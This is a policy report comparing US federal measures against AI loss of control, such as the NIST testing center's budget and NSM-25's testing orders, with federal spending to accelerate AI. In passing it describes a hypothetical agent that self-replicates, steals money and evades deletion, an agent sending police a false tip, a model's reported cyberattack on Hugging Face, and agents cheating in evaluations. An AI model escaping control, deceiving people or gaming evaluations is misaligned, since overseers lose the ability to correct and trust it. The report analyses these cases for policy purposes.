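# US government measures against AI loss of control and federal spending to accelerate AI, compared in scale

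## What is being compared and how federal money is counted

Since 2023 the United States government has treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both as a danger and as an industry to speed up. It has responded to the danger by setting up a small testing center in the Commerce Department, issuing some rules, funding some research, collecting voluntary pledges from AI companies and opening talks with China. It has also put money and credit into data centers, power, chips and AI research to speed up the industry, and has bought AI for its own civilian and military agencies. The sums for building and buying are far larger than those for addressing the danger, but people disagree about what to count, and the size of the gap depends on that choice.

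In this report, a caution measure is a federal act meant to detect, prevent or limit dangerous AI behavior, and an acceleration outlay is federal money or credit meant to speed the building, powering or adoption of AI. The term "outlay" is used loosely, since a loan guarantee or a large contract may involve little or no payment. Only some caution measures concern the possibility that AI systems escape human control.

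### Loss of control and the risks next to it

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. One example would be an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps on its own, that copies itself onto rented servers during a test and steals enough money to pay for them. It keeps running after its developer has deleted every known copy, and nobody directs it or knows how to stop it. An agent that escapes a test for an afternoon but halts when an engineer cuts the connection falls short of loss of control, because control was regained. Such an escape is still a warning, and this report counts measures designed to catch such an agent early as measures against loss of control.

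News reports use the phrase more freely. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes mounting reports of out-of-control agents, including one that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. That agent did something harmful without a human prompt, but it meets the definition only if its operators could not switch it off once they knew.

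Misuse is separate from loss of control because the system does what its user wants, and the user wants harm, as when a chatbot helps a person with no training in chemistry make a nerve agent. Accidents in ordinary software are also different. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was costly, but the program was not pursuing a goal of its own, and technicians knew how to undo the damage. Bias is a slant in a model's output, such as a chatbot praising one party's candidate and refusing to praise the other's. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists a July 2025 order to keep federal agencies from using models with ideological biases.

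Foreign access, finally, is a question of who holds the model. If a rival state's hackers copy the learned numbers that make an American model work, the rival state controls the copy, so it is still under someone's control. On 2 June 2026, Trump made protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries part of federal policy in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

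Officials, companies and reporters often group several of these problems under "AI safety", so a count can easily go wrong. The best example is the Commerce Department's testing center. The center commits to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" on its web page, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its list of duties does not include loss of control.

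One example of such work is DualChem, a test from October 2026 made up of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the center. Experts wrote the questions around tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, such as synthesis procedures, to learn how much a model could help a novice. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. The models mostly kept answering even when they had recognized a possible harmful use. DualChem is a caution measure against misuse rather than loss of control, because a model's answers to chemistry questions don't show whether it would disable the software that monitors it or obey a command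 to shut down.

Cyber testing is harder to classify. A model would probably need some skill at breaking into computers to get out of its developer's network, so testing that skill gives some idea of what an escaping model could do, but much less idea of whether it would try to escape. Judging by their subjects, a few of the center's other products relate more directly to whether developers keep control of their own systems. NIST lists among its news a CAISI publication on incident readiness and response during the training and evaluation of models, and the center's research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations.

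Testing agents for this is also harder than marking chemistry answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Evaluators have to inspect every step the agent took, or they will miss large mistakes made along the way. Kapoor said there is no standard process for this yet.

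### The testing center's three names

The center sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It has changed its name twice:

- **November 2023:** The Biden administration created it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives this date.
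- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The day comes from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. NIST (2025) confirmed in its own announcements that the center would stay where it was.
- **Autumn 2026:** It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact day is uncertain, but the name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

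CAISI's change of name to CAISSI is weak evidence of new work. Several of the duties the Commerce Department set out for CAISI in 2025 reappear on the CAISSI page almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI" and a named NIST laboratory changed to "NIST staff".

The center, which is the government office that evaluates frontier models, differs from the NIST AI Consortium, which brings outside organizations together to work on AI measurement. The Commerce Department announced the consortium in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and placed it under the institute. More than 280 companies, nonprofits and public bodies joined. *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that NIST announced the new name on 29 May 2026.

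### "Super Intelligence" as a federal term

The center's third name reflects a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in non-statutory documents such as letters, websites, reports and policy papers. A week earlier, at the United Nations, he had argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

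The new term covers exactly what the old one did. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes Trump's definition, which uses the meaning of "artificial intelligence" in title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted that meaning in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet objectives that humans have set.

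Researchers, unlike the federal government, reserve "superintelligence" for AI that would outdo humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Some people who worry about loss of control worry about that kind of system specifically. A federal document from late 2026 that uses "SI" is therefore not necessarily about superhuman AI, and its writer does not necessarily expect any. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House-led group that Trump created in October 2026, examines the risks and opportunities of AI in the everyday sense.

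Agencies adopted the term quickly. In *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and meeting recordings to describe NASA's rush to change its communications and digital systems, and some employees' unease about it. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles but did not change legal language or historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programs, solicitations and partnerships continued without interruption, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

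Agencies did not have to revise older regulations, contracts and grants, so those documents and the statutes still use "AI", while new agency reports about the same programs may use "SI". A search for either term alone will therefore miss part of the spending. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a statutory definition of SI within 60 days, by 28 November, and to assess whether it should widen or replace the old one. Only Congress could enact the new definition.

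### From a budget request to a payment

The President requests money, Congress appropriates it, and agencies spend it. Each step produces its own records and dollar figure, and the figures for a single program can differ considerably.

This section uses an imaginary office as an example. It would test whether AI agents obey shutdown commands and would cost $10 million a year, starting in fiscal 2027. A federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

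Early in 2026 the President sends Congress a budget request for the $10 million. The request is good evidence of what the White House wants, but it doesn't allow any agency to spend money. Congress may then pass an authorization, a law that sets up the office and permits, say, $15 million a year for it. The authorization doesn't provide the money either. Congress never funds some of the programs it authorizes, and it funds others for years after their authorization has run out.

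An appropriation is a law that lets the agency commit federal funds. Suppose Congress appropriates $8 million, usable for one year. The agency signs a $5 million contract with a testing laboratory and commits $2 million to salaries. These binding commitments, $7 million in all, are called obligations. After 30 September 2027, the agency can't make new obligations with the remaining $1 million. The Treasury makes payments, called outlays, as salaries and invoices fall due. It pays $4 million before the year ends and $3 million the year after.

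So one could put the same office in the same year at $15 million, $10 million, $8 million, $7 million or $4 million, and cite a document for each figure. An appropriation is the best guide to what Congress decided, while obligations are better evidence of what an agency did. Presidents have some influence between appropriation and obligation, but the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits their power to withhold money that Congress has provided. The present administration contests that limit.

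Congress rarely finishes its appropriations by 1 October. When it misses that date, it passes a stopgap, or continuing resolution, which usually funds agencies at about the previous year's rate and bars new programs. Under a stopgap from 1 October to 11 December, 72 days out of 365, an existing $10 million program would have a little under $2 million. The imaginary shutdown office would have no money and could not open, even if both chambers had voted for it in separate bills. Fiscal 2027 appropriations were still unsettled on 4 December 2026, and the stopgap then in force was due to expire on 11 December. Any fiscal 2027 figure from before 4 December is therefore a proposal or a temporary rate.

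Congress also provides some money outside the annual spending bills, and this money stays available for several years. Comparing it with an annual budget requires spreading it over those years, and there is usually more than one defensible way to do that.

### Ceilings, credit and small print

A contract's headline value can also exceed what the government pays. The contract ceiling is the most the government could pay under the contract. An agency might sign an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, commit to buying only $1 million of services, and order more if it needs them. Until it does, the obligation is $1 million. Grant announcements require similar care. NIST's news list includes both a definitive agreement with SandboxAQ for a $500 million award and a letter of intent to provide "up to $50 million" to Coherent Corp. A letter of intent normally binds neither party to the payment,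 so it is weaker evidence of spending than a signed award.

Loan guarantees are where large numbers mislead most. With a guarantee the government promises a lender that it will cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay. Since the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 the budget has recorded the expected cost of that promise over the life of the loan, in present value, and not the loan's face amount. Leaving out the discounting of future payments, the sum is roughly

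cost = (chance of default × share not recovered × loan) − fees.

If the government guarantees a $1 billion loan with a 10 percent chance of default, would lose 40 percent of the money in a default, and collects $10 million in fees, its expected cost is $40 million minus $10 million, or $30 million. If the borrower repays, the government pays out nothing and keeps the fees. A comparison should not treat the full $1 billion as spending, like an agency's annual appropriation, but should still take it into account, because without the guarantee a private lender might have refused the loan or charged far more for it.

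Congress often funds small programs by setting aside part of an agency's larger appropriation, so their budgets depend on how the clause is worded. "Up to $10 million" sets a maximum, and an agency that spends nothing has complied. "No less than $10 million" sets a minimum. Such a clause is binding if it is in the law itself. If it is in the explanatory statement that committees publish alongside the law, it is guidance that agencies usually follow but are not normally required to. The Associated Press reported that the testing center was allocated $10 million a year. Whether Congress guaranteed that money or only allowed it depends on which of the two phrases it used.

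## The budget of the government's AI testing center

Congress allowed the testing center "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2024 and again for fiscal 2026, wording that does not guarantee the full amount. In fiscal 2025, a full-year stopgap funding law kept the center running without any new decision about it. The Trump administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress had not settled the center's funding for that year by 4 December 2026.

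The table below tracks the center under its first two names, AISI and CAISI. The staff column covers all of NIST's AI work, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists positions by program and the center is one part of the AI program.

| Fiscal year | Requested for the center | Appropriated for the center | Positions in NIST's whole AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing, as the center did not yet exist | Up to $10 million | Not known |
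| 2025 | A share of $50.0 million that also covered other AI work | No new amount (full-year stopgap); $10 million by FedScoop's count | 81 |
| 2026 | No separate figure in NIST's summary | Up to $10 million | 93 |
| 2027 | $27 million ($28.0 million in NIST's slides) | Undecided on 4 December 2026 | 127 planned, 34 of them new posts for the center |

The number of positions overstates the number of people working, since some positions are vacant for part of the year. In fiscal 2025, the 81 AI positions amounted to the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The center's own headcount must be smaller, but it is unclear by how much. The closest thing to a figure is a ratio from a July 2026 commentary in Transformer. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British government's equivalent institute has more than three times as many staff as the center.

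### A new institute inside a smaller research budget

The Biden administration sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget in March 2023, eight months before it announced AISI, so the budget could not have included money for the institute. Early in 2024, two senators from each party wrote to the Senate's appropriators in support of funding it. The four later welcomed $10 million in what they called initial funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. NIST was to hire experts in evaluating what models can do and in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and to support a joint research center and the institute's consortium of outside organizations.

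None of this was extra money for NIST. In the same year, Congress cut NIST's research funding from $890 million to $857 million, according to Szakal's (2024) slides for the agency, *NIST Budget Update*. NIST could then move ("reprogram") up to $10 million of the $857 million from other purposes to AISI. If it moved the full amount, the rest of NIST's research would have had about $43 million less than the year before. Meanwhile, the
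 money in NIST's research account for community projects, which members of Congress pick for their own states and districts, rose from $62.5 million to over $222 million.

The first $10 million is weak evidence that Congress committed new resources to AI safety. It shows that appropriators wanted the institute to open but left NIST to find the money.

The administration's request for fiscal 2025 was more ambitious, though it is easy to overstate how much of it was for AISI. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, her May 2024 testimony to Congress, NIST director Locascio put the request at $50.0 million for both AISI and the goals of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She did not divide the sum between them, and the order had assigned NIST research and guidance well beyond AISI's own work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had already credited the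 full amount to AISI in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). In June 2024, Szakal listed the AI proposal as an increase of $47.7 million, also without a separate line for AISI.

Congress never voted on that proposal separately. It passed the full-year stopgap in March 2025, after the administration that made the request had left office, and NIST's research funding stayed at $857.2 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, slides, March 2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the center's 2025 funding at $10 million, the same as in 2024.

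### The $55 million in the 2026 law

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The law's explanatory statement, as quoted in *FY26 Appropriations*, Federal Budget IQ's analysis of the final bill, requires NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its ongoing AI research and measurement science and provides "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

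Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies covered by this bill must follow the directions in its explanatory statement, although such statements are usually only guidance. The $55 million is therefore a fairly firm minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole. The center's funding is much less secure because it is worded as "up to" an amount, which sets no minimum.

A website that credits the center with the whole $55 million has merged two separate clauses of the statement. The mistake is easy to make because the sums appear side by side, the larger one makes a better headline, and the center had "AI safety" in its name for its first year and a half. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) could mislead a reader in this way, because its headline gives only the total and the split of $10 million for the center and $45 million for other AI research appears in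 the text below. An April 2026 letter to House appropriators from ARI (2026) and some two dozen other organizations kept the sums apart and asked Congress to raise both.

The center's $10 million was about half of one percent of the $1.847 billion that Congress gave NIST for the year. In the same law, Congress provided $663.2 million through NIST's accounts for community research and construction projects.

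In fiscal 2025 NIST's AI program received $51.0 million in appropriations and obligated $38.2 million. NIST expected the program to obligate $70.0 million in fiscal 2026, more than that year's appropriation of $56.0 million, which suggests that it was carrying money over. The table in NIST's submission does not list the center separately, so it does not show whether the center used its full allowance each year or also fell short.

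### Ten million or eleven, and 27 or 28

Press reports put the center's fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, but NIST cited an "existing base of $11 million" when it asked for more. The base in a budget request is the starting point for the coming year, normally the last appropriation plus adjustments for things like pay and prices, so it can exceed what Congress provided.

NIST did not explain the extra million, but its tables allow a guess. They add $0.947 million of inflation adjustments to the AI program for 2027. If the center's base took in all of that, it would be

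$10.000 million + $0.947 million = $10.947 million,

which rounds to $11 million. Add the requested increase of $16.053 million and the total is exactly $27.000 million, the figure NIST gave. The fit is suspiciously good. It is also a little odd, because the adjustment is about 1.7 percent of the whole AI program, and the center's proportionate share would be only $0.17 million.

NIST may instead have put an extra $1 million of its general AI money into the center. The program's 2026 total of $56.0 million is $1 million above the minimum Congress set. Either way, the $11 million is NIST's planning figure and doesn't show that Congress raised the center's allocation.

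Sources also differ on the center's 2027 total. The June edition of the *NIST Budget Update* slides (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the center's budget rising by $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, but that is the increase for NIST's whole AI program. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, splits the increase into $0.947 million of adjustments and $16.053 million for the center, and puts the center's total at $27 million. The formal submission has the same total, so $27 million is the better number to use. The slides seem to have given the center an inflation adjustment that belongs to the whole program, or to have counted it twice.

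### What the extra money was for

The center's increase was the only program increase NIST requested for fiscal 2027. The administration proposed to cut NIST's total budget from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Much of that drop came from leaving out the community projects, but the proposal also cut quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and basic measurement. The request to more than double the center's budget despite these cuts shows that somebody in the administration valued it.

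NIST's stated reasons for a larger center were mostly about competition. It wrote that the expansion would speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It included the center's testing work under that heading, covering cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, weaknesses in leading Chinese models, and the general state of AI progress at home and abroad.

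NIST divided the increase in two. About $11 million, separate from the $11 million base, would pay for rapid testing of new American and foreign systems to identify their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models, work also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

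The submission lists the 34 new jobs by title. They include:

- five AI research scientists and five AI evaluation scientists
- four research engineers or scientists
- two senior specialists in cyber offense
- three administrative and technical support staff

Most of the remaining posts are for computer, data and physical scientists and IT specialists. Because people would join at different points in the year, NIST budgeted for 25 full-time staff rather than 34. Their pay and benefits would take about $5.1 million, roughly a third of the increase. Research contracts would take another $3.0 million, and smaller amounts would go to outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities.

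NIST chose to measure success by the number of reports published from rapid testing and evaluation of frontier models. With the funding increase, it planned to publish eight in fiscal 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, compared with four and five without it. The number of reports is easy to check, but a report on a Chinese model's political slant would count the same as one on whether an agent tries to evade its monitors.

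### Where Congress stood on 4 December 2026

The House got further than the Senate. Its appropriators approved a bill covering NIST by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the President had asked for, according to a June breakdown by Gates and Szakal. The breakdown covers only NIST's accounts and has no line for the center. The center's share can't be worked out from the total, because a House that accepted the President's other cuts could fund nearly all of his increase for the center, while one that restored some of those programs would have to find the money elsewhere.

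The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its text for NIST was marked as a draft for the committee's use before a vote. The summary in the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research in AI, quantum science and other fields at NIST and two other agencies, but gives no amount for the center. As of mid-November, committee chair Susan Collins had not announced whether or when members would debate the bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

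Trump signed another stopgap funding bill on 2 September, which runs to 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Until then the center continues at about its 2026 rate, with no money for the 34 new posts. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, thought Congress might extend the stopgap again rather than finish the regular bills. Each extension would further delay the center's expansion, even if nobody in Congress opposed it.

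### H.R. 9363 and the July hearing

The Commerce Department created the center without a statute of its own, so a future secretary could close or reshape it. Separately from the annual funding bills, H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make the center permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

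The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. That is less than the $27 million the administration had already requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the duties in the bill, and at the committee's June meeting he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

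The $100 million therefore has no formal standing, though it had support on the committee. Committee chair Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, favored authorizing more than $20 million but did not want to slow the bill down. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader discussion draft that would combine a statute for the center with rules on frontier models and limits on state AI laws. Roll Call links the $100 million to the withdrawn amendment and gives no sum for the draft.

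The committee returned to the subject on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified on the 2027 budget. Obernolte asked him whether the center had adequate resources. Kratsios agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported, and gave recruitment as the main reason. He said people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at a private company, so the center had to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Obernolte told him that the center needed closer to $100 million a year.

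The administration's request would only partly address the problem Kratsios described. It budgets $143,913 each for most of the new scientists and $169,279 each for the more senior ones. At those rates, NIST could hire more people but would do little to close the pay gap with AI companies. The request also includes money for contracts and equipment, which might help attract good researchers by giving them what they need to run serious tests.

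Obernolte directly connected the center's budget with loss of control. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" and said it underscored the urgency of the center's mission. His remark is good evidence of why one influential sponsor wanted more money for the center, but not of how the center was spending its existing budget. The administration had written its budget request in the spring, before the incident.

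### How much of the money concerns loss of control

The budget records do not show how much of the center's funding goes to work on loss of control. The stated purposes of the funding changed with the administration, but none set aside a sum for that work. In 2024 Szakal described AISI's $10 million as money for testing what models can do and for "research on AI safety", which could include loss of control among many other topics. The 2026 text that Federal Budget IQ quotes covers AI research, standards and testing. In its justification for the 2027 increase, NIST named cyber, chemical and biological threats but not loss of control.

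Job titles don't show how much of the budget goes to loss of control either. The two specialists in cyber offense might work on AI escape or on crime, and an evaluation scientist could test a model for obedience to shutdown commands or for knowledge of nerve agents. Dividing the money properly would require the center's spending by project or records of how its staff spent their time.

The records support only an upper and a lower limit on the center's spending on loss of control. The upper limit is about $30 million, the total the center could spend over fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 if it used its full allowance every year. Its work on cyber, chemical and biological misuse must have taken a good part of that. The lower limit is zero, because these documents show no money that Congress or NIST explicitly assigned to loss of control.

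## The 2024 national security memorandum's testing provisions

For about 19 months, the testing center was under presidential orders to look for dangers that include loss of control. President Biden gave the orders in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which he signed on 24 October 2024, as his 2023 executive order on AI required. He told AISI and several security agencies to test frontier models for specific dangers by specific dates. Companies did not have to take part, and the orders came with no money. Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, and its replacement has no role for the center.

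The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is 21 pages long in the official edition, and about five of those pages are on managing AI's risks. A separate annex is classified.

### Who was to test for what

Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing frontier models before and after public release. AISI would lead the unclassified tests, and agencies that hold secrets about weapons and hacking would run the classified ones. The White House set the deadlines in days from signing, and the table shows them as dates.

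| Who tests | For what | Deadline | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons; harmful autonomous behavior; building other dangerous models | At least two unreleased models by 22 April 2025 | The developer, the national security adviser and other agencies; the President in a yearly report, first due 21 July 2025 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Offensive cyber capability | Able to test by 21 February 2025 | AISI, within 30 days of each evaluation, so far as secrecy rules allow |
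| Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological dangers | Able to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April 2025 | AISI, on the same terms; the President in a yearly report, first due 21 July 2025 |
| Energy Department, with Homeland Security and AISI | Chemical and biological threats (classified tests) | Plan by 22 May 2025; pilot project by 21 July 2025 | AISI, on the same terms; the plan itself goes to the national security adviser |

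In outline, a company about to release a model would have offered it to AISI, which would test it and share the findings, along with any fixes it thought necessary before release. The company could also make the model available to the Energy Department, which would have 30 days to complete a first evaluation of the model's nuclear and radiological knowledge. The department would test the model as it stood and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that might bring out more dangerous abilities. If any agency decided that people could use the model to significantly harm public safety, AISI would pass the warning and any recommendations to the company. The memorandum would not have stopped the company from releasing the model anyway.

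Companies could also decline testing at the start. The memorandum required AISI to "pursue" testing of two unreleased models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so AISI could have met its obligation by asking, even if every company had refused. The NSA and Energy Department tests were voluntary for companies too.

AISI had further tasks due by 22 April 2025, including benchmarks for general abilities such as coding and mathematics, and guidance for developers on managing risks. Its yearly report to the President was to cover what the tests found, whether any fixes had worked, and how adequate the testing methods were. The public text did not require anyone to publish test results. Agencies would evaluate the systems they were considering for their own national security work themselves, and AISI had no say over those systems.

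### The clauses that bear on loss of control

Two items on AISI's testing list relate to loss of control. AISI was to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". A more general list of AISI's subjects includes "system autonomy", which the memorandum does not define.

Both items cover misuse as well as loss of control. If a criminal leaves an agent to run an extortion campaign alone for a month, the agent is behaving maliciously and autonomously, but this is still misuse. A model that can build other dangerous models might help a hostile government make a cyberweapon. It might also train its own successors faster than people can check them, the possibility that worries many researchers on loss of control.

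Like the center's cyber tests, the list covers what models can do rather than what they would do. To test the second item, an evaluator might give an agent rented servers and tell it to train a smaller model that breaks into websites. Success would show that the agent could do this, but not that it would do so without instructions. The list ended with "other risks identified by AISI", so AISI was free to test for uninstructed behavior too, but Biden did not order it to.

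The classified testing covered only misuse. The NSA was to measure how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to measure how far models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks, and the planned chemical and biological tests concerned "deliberate" threats. AISI was therefore the only office explicitly ordered to test for anything close to loss of control, and it had at most $10 million a year for all its work. Its guidance for developers had to cover weapons, cyberattacks, harassment, impersonation, and general questions such as how to check that safeguards work, but it was not required to cover autonomy.

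### The orders to speed AI up

In the same memorandum, Biden told agencies to help the AI industry grow and to use more AI themselves:

- **Talent:** The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments were to use "all available legal authorities" to bring in foreign experts in AI and chips.
- **Power and data centers:** The White House chief of staff's office was to coordinate faster permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure, including power plants and transmission lines.
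- **Chips and computing:** The military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned computing facilities. Several departments were to invest public money in strategic AI technologies under powers they already had.
- **Adoption:** A working group was to recommend ways to buy AI faster, and agencies were to speed up their approval of AI for national security systems.

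Nearly all of these orders use "shall", as the testing orders do, so their relative strength depends on the words that follow. "All available legal authorities" is about as strong as such language gets. The memorandum required AISI only to "pursue" its first tests and the Energy Department only to "seek to develop" its nuclear testing. Its order to the NSA was firmer because it required the agency to develop the capability.

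The memorandum set more deadlines for testing than for the work on visas, permits and investment, much of which was to continue indefinitely. Agencies were already issuing visas and permits, but they had to start most of the testing from nothing, and a new program needs a start date. The extra deadlines therefore don't show that testing was more urgent.

Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the 2024 presidential election. Only two of its numbered deadlines fell before he left office on 20 January 2025, one for a group on buying AI and the other for a group to coordinate agencies' AI policies. The first testing deadline came a month into Trump's term, so his officials would decide whether to meet it.

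The memorandum provided no money for either testing AI or accelerating it. Its closing provisions make everything "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies had to pay for new duties from existing budgets or ask Congress for more. This was probably harder for AISI, which was a year old and had to hire people who could do the tests, than for the Defense and Energy departments, which could follow the computing orders by adjusting facilities they were already planning.

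### What the agencies carried out

On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a way to implement the memorandum. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to contribute staff expertise and technical facilities, develop new evaluation methods together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

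The taskforce's listed subjects were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list was open-ended, but it did not include autonomy or the use of AI to build AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten laboratories, described the work similarly. Jessica Baweja, one of its two representatives, said the taskforce could help determine what risks models might pose to the public and whether they "could be used for harmful activities" (PNNL, 2024).

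TRAINS outlasted the administration that created it. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and evaluators from across the government were using it to give feedback on the center's tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Biden had asked for only two. It is hard to know how much of this testing resulted from NSM-25, because NIST did not break the evaluations down by date or danger, and it tied its latest company agreements to the Commerce secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

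Less is known about the classified tests. The NSA and the Energy Department did not have to announce when they were ready, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether they met their February 2025 deadlines. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, an anonymous former federal official said that when intelligence agencies looked at models in the past, the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected the model to do. The official thought that by spring 2026 the government felt ready to test a model without that help. This is one person's account, but it suggests that early classified testing was less independent than Biden's orders implied.

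Officials also worked on AI adoption in Biden's last months. In late November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released guidance on acquiring and using foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to the law firm Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*.

### How Trump replaced the memorandum

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day back in office but left the memorandum, NSM-25, in place for more than 16 months. Before he took office, the Institute for Law & AI had noted that he could rescind it immediately, but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. Trump ended it with a single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He would hardly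 have needed that sentence if NSM-25 had already lapsed, so it was probably in force until then, whether or not agencies still met its deadlines.

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint is about testing frontier models. The complaint about vendors also seems inconsistent with Biden's memorandum, which directed officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete.

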